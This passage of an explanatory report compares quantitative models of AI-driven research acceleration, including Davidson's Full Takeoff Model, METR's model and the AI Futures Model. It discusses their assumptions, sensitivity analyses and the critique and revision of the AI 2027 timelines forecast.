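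They also offer a counter-argument, that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute was growing and they had no reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could look for algorithms that work well with little compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid progress on a fixed supply of chips might then still be possible, but we could not infer its speed from the historical rate.

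### Narrow gains and growth spurts

Cunningham and his co-authors also divide capability, treated so far as a single quantity, into narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms and broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the research loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising code, and algorithmic efficiency could accelerate, while abilities that depend on scarce data improved slowly. They think such an acceleration would probably favour tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and software. Progress might later spread to other abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

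The loop can also stall once AI has exhausted the improvements it is good at making. Suppose training requires two processes, each of which initially uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even unlimited progress on that one can only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt.

In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about where the limit lies for other tasks or better agents.

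### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that any number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. His model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks are complements, so progress on some cannot fully make up for delay on others.

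If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks almost without limit, and humans hold up the rest. Tadepalli shows that research output can then be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could produce alone, where α is the automated share and σ now describes substitution between tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, the maximum is 10 times if σ is 0 and about 370 times at his central value of 0.61. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Explosive growth therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot compensate for a shortage of the other.

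A σ below 1 does not rule out an explosion in Tadepalli's model, where automation keeps raising the ceiling, but it practically does in Whitfill and Wu's, where the weight on compute never changes. The models also describe different bottlenecks, which are human-only tasks in Tadepalli's and experimental compute in Whitfill and Wu's.

Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. He divides the logarithm of efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, by the logarithm of research staff growth, about 2.4-fold, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks to estimate how fast the human-only share of work is shrinking. After removing the part of the trend he attributes to growing compute, he gets 3.45.

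Both returns are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, and 95% of the results lay between 0.45 and 2.52 for efficiency and between 0.60 and 8.22 for capability. Both requirements held in 49% of draws, only the capability requirement in 37%, only the efficiency requirement in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of draws.

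All of those draws use the same equations, which leave out experimental compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, an explosion could fail for a reason that no draw includes. The model also counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as higher efficiency on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by better research judgement.

### Reporting several structures

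A modeller can vary λ and β thousands of times without learning what a different equation would have given. The remedy is to run several equations from the same starting point and publish each result. The table does this for the accelerating example, with a weight of 0.5 on experimental compute in the equations that include it. The figures are calculated directly from the equations and are not forecasts.

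| Structure | Efficiency after 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, instant feedback | 3.5 times | 217 | Infinite at about 4.6 years |
| Labour only, new AI researchers every six months | 2.8 | 49 | 8,900 |
| Labour and compute, σ = 1 | 2.8 | 17 | 80 |
| Labour and compute, σ = 0.5 | 2.8 | 12 | 32 |

Three of the four structures give the same figure after one year, to one decimal place, but after five years the largest of those three results is about 280 times the smallest. As with the choice of β, a good fit to the first year would provide very little evidence for choosing among them.

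The report should keep the results separate, as Whitfill and Wu's paper does. The average of their two estimates of σ is 1.24, which would make the inputs to AI research substitutes, although one of the two estimates implies the opposite. If a modeller combines model structures into one probability, the weights are a judgement, and readers need to see them to apply their own.

For each structure, the modeller should say what evidence would count against it. A company's record of generation times can help test the second row, and an experiment that varied staff and compute separately could help test the last two. The spread across the four rows is still only a minimum, because they all keep λ and β constant and none includes algorithms that wait for compute or tasks that AI cannot do.

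## Translating AI capability into automated research

AI can replace researchers in the feedback equation only to the extent that it can do their work. A modeller therefore needs one rule to convert effective compute into the share of research tasks that AI can do, and another to convert that share into faster research. Nobody has observed most of the range that either rule must cover, and the Full Takeoff Model, METR's model and the AI Futures Model make different assumptions about it.

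### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson assumes that an AI trained with the algorithms of 2020 could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks if its training used 10^32 arithmetic operations, and all of them if it used 10^36. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. A task counts only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority.

The 10^36 figure is based on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She used analogies with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate the compute needed to train AI that would make economic growth about ten times as fast. Her median was 10^35 operations. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson multiplied this by ten because he expected AI that can do all cognitive tasks to be harder to build. His requirement was more than 100 billion times the compute used in the largest training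 run he knew of in July 2022, which was about 3 × 10^24 operations.

The gap between 10^32 and 10^36 is a separate judgement. Davidson listed eight considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | What it implies for the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of existing AI | Limits how early the gap can begin | 3 |
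| Some tasks need training on much longer problems | More than 100,000-fold | 2 |
| Differences in compute needed between domains | About 100,000-fold | 4 |
| Gains from more compute within one domain | About 100,000-fold | 3 |
| Brain sizes of animals | About 1,000-fold | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 100-fold to 1,000-fold | 3 |
| Practical difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

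The evidence behind each row is thin. For gains within one domain, Davidson compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much effective compute. He guessed that two more jumps of that size, or roughly 100,000 times as much compute, would separate AI that can do a fifth of language tasks from AI that can do all of them. For human brains, he inferred from published correlations that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. At that rate, an AI model ten times as large would gain about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so the larger model would need 100 times as much. Davidson thinks this gap is too low because AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it can take over the easy ones early.

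He settled on a gap of 10,000-fold but would not be surprised by one of 10-fold or 100-million-fold. His two numbers also depend on each other, so a user who changes only one of them in the model is no longer following his reasoning. If full automation needed only 10^30 operations, he would expect a gap of 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and if it needed 10^38 or more, a gap of 100,000-fold to a million-fold.

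Davidson writes in a summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that he interpolates between the two requirements to get the levels in between. The program also uses the size of the gap to set the levels below 20%, so evidence that hard tasks need more compute can, oddly, lower the requirement for easy ones. If new evidence showed that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than he assumed, and did not change the requirement for 20%, the program would lower the requirement for automating 5% of tasks from about 4 × 10^30 operations to about 3 × 10^29.

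At each time step, the program multiplies software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run, and uses that to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do. It also checks that there is enough compute to run AI in place of the people who did those tasks. When AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors are assumed to "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and research budgets grow faster too. If the requirement for the easy tasks is lower, investors wake up sooner.

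The share of automated tasks then determines the speed-up. If AI automates half the tasks, people can put twice the effort into the other half, so output at least doubles. AI may also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise output 8-fold.

He adds another limit for work that neither people nor AI can do because it requires machines or, in software research, compute for experiments. His "wild guess" is that, with no additional equipment, unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would speed up hardware research about 100-fold and raise gross domestic product about 6-fold.

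### METR's model

METR's model replaces the two compute requirements with a smooth curve. Kwa makes the automated share f a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of effective compute E, which comes to

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

E_half is the effective compute (E) at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v is how fast the automated fraction of tasks (f) rises as E grows. Under Amdahl's law, automation speeds up human labour by a factor of 1/(1−f). If a project needs 100 hours of human work, an f of 0.5 leaves 50 hours, so the staff finish twice as fast. An f of 0.99 leaves one hour, so they finish 100 times as fast.

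Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The table, calculated from his formula, shows how much effective compute AI would need relative to the halfway point.

| Share automated | Speed-up of human labour | Extra compute if 1/v is 1.5 | Extra compute if 1/v is 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | None | None |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 240 million times |

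Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. He also finds it intuitive that, once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains. These are reasonable grounds for a default, but not evidence that research tasks are distributed this way.

The formula for the speed-up also assumes that automated tasks take people no time. If someone has to check the AI's work, and checking takes a twentieth of the time the task used to take, the speed-up falls only from 2 to 1.9 when f is 0.5, but from 100 to about 17 when f is 0.99. An error in this assumption would therefore be hard to detect from measurements made today, even though it would later change the result sixfold.

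Research also needs compute, so under Kwa's exponents, a 100-fold increase in labour alone makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Most of the remaining growth in his projections therefore comes from growing compute and software gains that accumulate over several years.

Both models treat tasks as complements, as does the AI Futures Model. They differ in the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.67 in Davidson's best guess, 0.33 for coding in the AI Futures Model and zero in Kwa's. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the ceiling that Tadepalli uses gives these speed-ups of labour:

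| Model | 50% automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 8 times | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI Futures Model, coding only | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 |
| METR's model | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Actual runs stay below these ceilings where compute is limited. Even so, readers can infer little about the speed of research from a forecast such as "AI will do 99% of research by 2032" unless the modeller also specifies how far tasks can substitute for one another.

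### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The first stage is automating coding, and its main milestone is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the later stages, AI matches the research taste of the best human researchers and then reaches superintelligence. Better taste drives most of the acceleration in these stages because experimental compute limits what additional coding can contribute.

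Kwa's model does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so it cannot project what happens after AI takes over the research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading system's training run. The addition accounts for part of the delay that Ord calls generation time and makes the projected takeoff somewhat slower.

Coding is only part of research, so making it faster speeds up research by less. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) combines code and other work in a formula that raises each to the power of its share of working time. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 20 times as fast while other work does not speed up, output rises by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5. If code cannot substitute for the other work at all, output rises by a factor of only 1.9. The AI Futures Model requires a similar conversion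 to get from a coding speed-up to AI progress.

Its curve for the automated share of coding is also logistic, but the ceiling is 105% instead of Kwa's 100%. The modellers think it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would always stay beyond AI, and a curve with a 100% ceiling never reaches full automation. Theirs reaches it when an otherwise identical curve with Kwa's ceiling is at 95%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The exact number matters less than the decision to let the curve cross 100%, because the crossing gives a date for the arrival of the automated coder.

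### From time horizons to uplift

The modellers originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They converted the trend in time horizons over time into a relation between time horizon and effective compute. They then guessed the time horizon an automated coder would have and extended the relation to that horizon. The model's projection of effective compute gave the date when the required level would be reached. Using this method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because METR had revised its tests and measured new systems.

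In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead gave two reasons for relying less on time horizons. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will take less effective compute than the last, and different answers lead to vastly different dates. Of their three anchors, they gave the most weight to coding uplift. They also added company revenue and kept time horizons, because these are easier to measure than uplift.

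For uplift, they extrapolate the speed-up factor minus 1, so that AI that gives no help scores zero. Kwa's formula shows why this is a natural quantity to use. If uplift is 1/(1−f), then

uplift − 1 = f/(1−f) = (E / E_half)^v

When effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus 1 therefore doubles at regular intervals. The simple uplift extrapolation and METR's model make nearly the same assumption about automation, though one applies it to coding and the other to research as a whole. In Kwa's model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, so his range for v implies a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months.

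Kokotajlo's median for coding is 5 months, at the fast end of that range. It is based mainly on two surveys of Anthropic employees, adjusted by the judgement of a few people. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months between the surveys. If the survey results are accurate, uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

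His other two medians are a present uplift of 2 and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, so uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, uplift is 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. Uplift reaches 20 after just over 21 months, or about May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

A poor guess about the endpoint changes the result of this extrapolation only slightly. Kokotajlo used a lower uplift at the automated coder than the full model's median of 32, because AI can also do coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 would delay the forecast by only three and a half months. The starting point matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's measurements, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and starting there delays the automated coder until spring 2030. Starting from the survey figure of 4, with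 a doubling time of 3.5 months, brings it forward to about mid-2027.

The full model adds feedback from automated research, and uplift minus 1 doubles faster as coding nears full automation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update quoted the model's website as putting Kokotajlo's median under the uplift anchor at October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple calculation. The 10th to 90th percentile range was November 2026 to May 2031.

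Another reader objected that making programmers faster is different from replacing them. If people do one essential task that AI cannot do, their uplift may be enormous even though the AI would produce nothing without them. A reply in the same discussion defended uplift as a proxy, arguing that AI is gradually taking on more of the work until it can do all of it. Coding may well develop that way, but the uplift data cannot confirm it in advance. A company with an uplift of 20 could be about to automate the remaining tasks or could be stuck with them for years. In the model, the ceiling above 100% guarantees that these tasks will eventually be automated.

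### Revenue as an anchor

For the revenue anchor, the modellers relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its ECI score. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points, and in the model the score currently rises 15 points a year. They guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching the automated coder and extrapolate the relation to that revenue. Because they expect growth to slow, their median for current revenue growth is 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At 6-fold growth, a revenue guess that is ten times too high delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by about 15 months.

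Revenue has the advantage that people pay for what AI does for them. But it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for customers, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Readers pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while capability rises, and that wider adoption or generous financing could push revenue up while capability stays the same. Nobody can check the guess about the endpoint either, because no AI company has yet built an automated coder.

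### What the agreement among the anchors shows

The three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder. The AI Futures Project calls this "a somewhat encouraging sign" that its forecasts are robust. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods agreed "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The measurements are at least partly independent, because METR's tests, surveys of programmers and company accounts have different sources of error. An exaggerated survey answer, for example, does not change a company's revenue. The modellers also didn't search dozens of indicators for two that fitted. A comment under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* listed uplift studies and revenue as possible alternatives to time horizons months before they became anchors.

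The dates are much less independent than the measurements, because each date depends on an endpoint or a growth rate that nobody has observed, and the same people supplied those values. Someone who already expects an automated coder around 2028 will probably find a revenue, a time horizon and an uplift trend plausible if they fit that expectation, even without calculating the dates they imply. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that subconscious bias is possible. The modellers tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

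All three anchors also feed into the same projection of effective compute, and differ mainly in the level at which they place the automated coder. If growth in compute slows more than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Halstead notes that the underlying data series had not been updated since December 2025.

The spread of each estimate is another reason for caution. The 10th and 90th percentiles for the uplift anchor are four and a half years apart. If three methods had independent errors that large, their medians would usually differ by a year or more. Close agreement could be luck, but shared judgement explains it at least as well.

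The agreement is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, but weak evidence that the date is right. Checking consistency still has some value, since a revenue anchor pointing to 2045 would have exposed a problem. Halstead used the same model, but judged its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. All these forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not allow for governments or companies slowing it down.

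A more demanding test would have a different group estimate each anchor's inputs, without knowing the other groups' answers or the resulting dates. The anchors also yield predictions that observers can check sooner. Kokotajlo's medians imply a coding uplift of about 3.3 in February 2027 and 6.3 in August 2027, while the revenue anchor implies that the leading developer's revenue will grow about five- to sevenfold over the year. If revenue grew that fast and uplift stayed near 2, the anchors would no longer agree, and the modellers would have to decide which one to rely on.

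## Which assumptions move the results most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. It helps researchers decide what to measure first and helps readers see which guesses a forecast depends on. In the AI Futures Model, for example, better evidence on many of the 33 parameters would barely change the forecast dates.

### Three methods

The simplest method is to vary one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to its central value, moves one from the low end of its range to the high end, records how the output changes, and puts it back before moving the next. For 33 inputs this takes only 67 runs. However, the method measures each input's effect only with the others at their central values, so it misses what happens when two inputs are unfavourable together.

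Davidson used Monte Carlo sampling for the Full Takeoff Model. This method covers combinations of input values and gives a distribution of dates, but readers can't tell from the distribution alone which inputs made it wide.

Variance-based indices divide the spread among the inputs. If Y is the output and X_i is one input, the first-order index of that input is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

The modeller finds the numerator by holding X_i at one value, averaging the output over all the other inputs, repeating this for every other value of X_i, and taking the variance of those averages. S_i is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_i.

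If the inputs are independent and their effects add up, the first-order indices S_i sum to 1. If the sum is lower, the remainder comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An input's total index is S_i plus the contribution of every interaction involving that input. An input with a low first-order index and a high total index matters mainly in combination with others, and a modeller who varied one parameter at a time might wrongly dismiss it.

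### Near and distant targets

The research feedback equation shows how the methods work. Suppose again that AI does all the research, compute is fixed and λ is 0.6. Two inputs are uncertain. β lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with a central value of 0.6, and algorithmic efficiency initially grows between twofold and fivefold a year, with a central value of threefold. The time needed for efficiency to rise by a factor of G is

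t = [1 − G^(−(λ−β))] / [(λ − β) · g]

where g is the natural logarithm of the initial yearly growth factor. When β equals λ, the time is ln G / g. The dates below come from solving this equation directly, and no published model contains them.

| Gain in efficiency | β from 0.4 to 0.8 | Initial growth from 5-fold to 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 to 2.7 years | 1.4 to 3.3 years |
| 100-fold | 2.7 to 6.9 years | 2.9 to 6.6 years |
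| Million-fold | 4.3 to 68 years | 8.6 to 20 years |

For a tenfold gain, varying initial growth produces a range of dates about twice as wide as varying β does. For a hundredfold gain the two ranges are nearly equal, and for a millionfold gain the range from β is more than five times as wide. This is because initial growth changes the time needed to reach any gain by the same proportion, while the effect of β builds up with each doubling. With β at 0.8, the growth rate falls to 63% of its starting value after a tenfold gain and to 6% after a millionfold gain.

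Varying the inputs together widens the range. With β at 0.4 and fivefold initial growth, a hundredfold gain takes 1.9 years. With β at 0.8 and twofold growth, it takes 10.9 years, four years longer than the slowest case in the table. The variance-based indices below treat three values of β (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and three of initial growth (twofold, threefold and fivefold) as equally likely, so each target has nine dates.

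| Gain in efficiency | Variance due to β alone | Due to initial growth alone | Due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| 100-fold | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| Million-fold | 81% | 10% | 10% |

(The last row exceeds 100% because of rounding.)

A ranking of parameters therefore applies to only one output. This matters for research priorities because researchers can measure efficiency growth today, but nobody has observed β under automated research. Better measurement of current progress could remove most of the uncertainty about a tenfold gain but very little about a millionfold one.

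The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each assumption, so it is partly a guess when the modeller guesses those ranges. If β lay between 0.5 and 0.7, the time to a hundredfold gain would vary only from 3.4 to 5.3 years, and initial growth would clearly matter more than β.

### Inputs that depend on each other

The calculation above draws β and initial growth independently. Modellers often do this so that they can choose a range for each input separately. The independence assumption is probably wrong here. Modellers infer λ/β by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, so the same measurement of past progress affects both inputs.

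Suppose research effort has grown threefold a year, λ is 0.6, and efficiency is still growing at its historical pace when AI takes over the research. If that pace is fivefold a year, β is 0.41 and a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 1.9 years. Threefold growth implies a β of 0.6 and takes 4.2 years, while twofold growth implies a β of 0.95 and takes 16.6 years. Drawing the growth rate and β independently would often combine a fast start with steeply diminishing returns, or a slow start with mild ones. The two effects would partly cancel out, so the spread of times would look too narrow.

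Drawing parameters independently can also make the spread too wide. The pairs of λ and β discussed earlier, 0.3 with 0.2 and 0.9 with 0.6, both give a return of 1.5 and so fit the same steady history. If a program draws λ from 0.3 to 0.9 and β separately from 0.2 to 0.6, the return can be anything from 0.5 to 4.5. Many of those runs contradict the history the modeller used to set the ranges.

Kwa draws every parameter of METR's model independently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead correlates the inputs that determine how fast AI improves at coding with those that determine how fast it improves at research taste. Some inputs also speed up progress both before and after coding is automated. As a result, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same runs.

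In 17% of all runs, better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027, the share is 35%. Kokotajlo is not sure that this correlation between early dates and fast takeoff is right. He suggests that if automation comes late, developers will have accumulated so much compute by then that takeoff could be extremely fast. Someone who shares that view should not use the model's early runs to judge how fast an early takeoff would be, at least without changing the correlation first.

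### Published sensitivity results

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and put it on a website where users can change the inputs. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the site's ranking of parameters by importance comes from "a superficial sensitivity analysis". Epoch AI considered the Monte Carlo analysis, with 10,000 samples, especially important. It repeated that analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks, so readers can see the effect of that one contested input.

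With Davidson's settings, the model originally gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. These observable inputs changed the result by about a decade, without any new evidence about how research works after automation.

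Kwa plotted the median year of 99% automation in METR's model against each parameter, drawing the other parameters at random. The variance-based index uses a close equivalent, with averages instead of medians. Two parameters had large effects: β and the speed of automation, v. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is 2034. Slow automation delays the median to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, meaning AI needs a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. METR's model gives dates after 2036 only when β is high and automation is slow.

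The share of research output that depends on labour rather than compute has little effect on these dates. Kwa attributes this to both inputs growing quickly in his model, so progress continues whichever one matters more. The result does not apply to a developer with fixed compute, for whom labour's share can determine whether growth accelerates.

Kwa's ranking leaves out his schedules for compute and staff and the initial growth of efficiency. He gave these inputs no range, so they could not contribute to the variance in the results, however important they are. Yet he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties. He also thinks that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it, and he describes a wall as including slower growth of compute and staff around 2030. His finding that most parameters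 have modest effects therefore applies only to those he varied.

METR points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This factor is how much effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, each doubling of AI's time horizon requires relative to the previous doubling. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last. At 1, every doubling requires the same number, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount.

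The effect of this factor depends on the other inputs, so knowing the factor alone isn't enough to tell whether the model will give a date in the early 2030s or the late 2040s. With Kokotajlo's values for the other inputs, a factor of 1 gives an automated coder in 2034, five years later than with his preferred setting. If he also assumes that time horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date becomes 2030.

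Takeoff in the same model depends most on the research taste slope, which is how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments as effective compute grows. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh β, the growing difficulty of finding improvements, each doubling of AI's research speed-up comes sooner than the last, even without more compute or better coding. With the modellers' median values, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving, but the doublings get faster in 38% of runs.

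The modellers estimated the slope for research taste from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. No one knows whether research taste will improve at a similar pace. Evidence about time horizons could therefore settle much of the disagreement about when coding will be automated but leave the speed of takeoff almost as uncertain.

### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

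The growth factor was in dispute before the AI Futures Model existed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a simpler model alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. This earlier model projected the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Two months later a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model.

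The simpler of the model's two versions extended the trend in time horizons until they reached the length thought necessary for a superhuman coder. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

t₁ · (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

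If the first doubling of the time horizon takes t₁ and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, the total time for n doublings approaches t₁/(1 − d) as n grows. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even without any speed-up from automated research. The present time horizon does not appear in the formula, so changing it does not move that date.

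Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten years. Direct calculation from the formula, counting 2,000 working hours to a year, shows that AI reaches that horizon in 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes and in 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. A starting point 60 billion times lower therefore delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, whereas it would add more than 13 years on an exponential curve with the same first doubling time.

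The accelerating path of the feedback equation is also insensitive to its starting value. Its singularity at 4.6 years depends on the initial growth rate and on λ − β, but not on the initial level of efficiency. Such insensitivity therefore doesn't prove a programming error, but it does mean that the original model's date depended almost entirely on t₁ and d. Every run of that model used the same d, so a Monte Carlo analysis could not show how much the date depended on it. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 would have moved that model's singularity from 45 months to 90.

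titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. So the data could not justify the choice of curve, and titotal found the theoretical arguments for it weak.

### The reply and the revision

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data. It argues that a user who lowers the starting value, AI's present time horizon, should also lengthen the first doubling. On this view, the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI is, so AI with a shorter time horizon is at an earlier and slower part of the same curve.

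Adjusting the first doubling time along with the starting time horizon changes the result a good deal. If the present time horizon is really 7.5 minutes instead of 15 and the user changes nothing else, the superhuman coder arrives less than a month later. If the user also lengthens the first doubling to five months, so that AI reaches 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay is five months. The reply is right about how to use such a curve, but the original program treated the two inputs as separate, so anyone who changed only the starting value, as the design allowed, got a misleading answer.

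The modellers defended the superexponential curve with two arguments. AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. They also expect the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, to carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does. The first argument is fairly strong if one accepts their definition of a time horizon, but it doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential. The modellers concede that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is near an infinite horizon.

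There is even less evidence for the value of d. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be before working out what value of d his estimates implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. In the original formula, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the singularity arrives at 64 months if d is 0.93 and at 15 months if d is 0.7. He chose a median of 0.92 for the new model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly, and he describes the choice as highly uncertain.

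The critique also exposed a bug. To estimate how much AI would speed up research between the present (a factor of about 1.1) and the arrival of the superhuman coder (8.5), the program interpolated between the logarithms of those two numbers, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from each number first and add it back afterwards, which gives 1.87. titotal's backtest served as verification of the code: run backwards, the faulty version produced past speed-ups below 1, which would mean AI had once slowed researchers down. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months.

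Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and the modellers' own smaller corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project considers revisions of this size normal in a young field and argues that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model with neither strong theoretical support nor a record of matching data, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland largely agrees with the advice about plans, but points out that someone deciding whether to start law school has to make at least an implicit assumption about the date.

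The December 2025 model made the growth factor an uncertain input and moved the forecast date again. With every parameter at its median, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the original model to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives, and about one year each to new parameter values, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute.

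Those last three years came mostly from changes to the model's structure. The original equations had no term for experimental compute and did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research, so sampling their inputs could not have revealed either flaw.

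## Estimating the return to research from past progress and other fields

Modellers have no data from automated research, so they estimate the return to research, r, from fields where people did the work. The estimates range from about 0.25 for the US economy to about 5 for computer chips, with most software fields in between. Since growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1, the choice of field can determine whether a simulation shows accelerating growth.

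### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimate of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, comes from what *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls the naive method. In their data on image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on deep learning for computer vision. Their estimate of r, 1.45, implies that this number doubled about every 13 months.

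The method can fail badly when growth is uneven. The return to research is defined in terms of cumulative effort, which keeps rising even if the number of researchers stays the same. If a team of constant size made steady progress, its yearly effort would not grow, so dividing by that growth would give an infinite return.

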